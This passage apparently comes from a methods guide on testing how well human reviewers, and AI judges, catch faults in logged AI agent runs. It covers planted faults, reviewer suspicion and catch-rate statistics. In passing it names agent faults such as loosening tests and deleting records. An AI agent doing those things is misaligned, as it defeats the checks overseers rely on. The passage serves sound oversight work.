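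Planted faults are often too obvious. The clearest sign is that nearly all reviewers catch them in every format, so the test can't show whether one format works better. A fault that nobody catches is equally uninformative. Testers can also include some faults that the agent made on its own. If reviewers catch a much smaller share of those, the planted faults are too easy.

Reviewers who know about the planted faults may search harder than usual. One of the programmers, after learning of a failed task, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Reviewers should know that they are in a test, but they don't need to know how many runs are faulty or what the faults are. The team can compare reviewers' behaviour in the test with their ordinary work to see whether it has changed. If they normally send back 3% of all runs but flag 15% of the sound runs in the test,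 they have become more suspicious.

An AI model could replace the reviewers and read thousands of runs overnight, but it may miss different faults. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), AI judges of clinical notes had particular trouble with omissions. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. But the two studies used different material, and the people who checked written reasoning for Park and colleagues missed more omissions than contradictions. So the team can't assume that people and models will differ in the same way on its own runs. It can give both the same sample of runs and compare the results fault by fault, since a model that finds as many faults as people do may still catch different ones.

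Finally, a format that does well on the faults in the test may do badly on others, like the filtered log that showed loosened tests but hid most deleted records. An average can also hide differences between the kinds of fault tested, so the team should report the catch rate for each kind. With 100 judgements spread evenly over five kinds, each rate rests on only 20 judgements and has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points when the rate is near 60%. That is enough to spot a kind of fault that reviewers almost never catch, but the team would need a larger test to compare formats on each kind.
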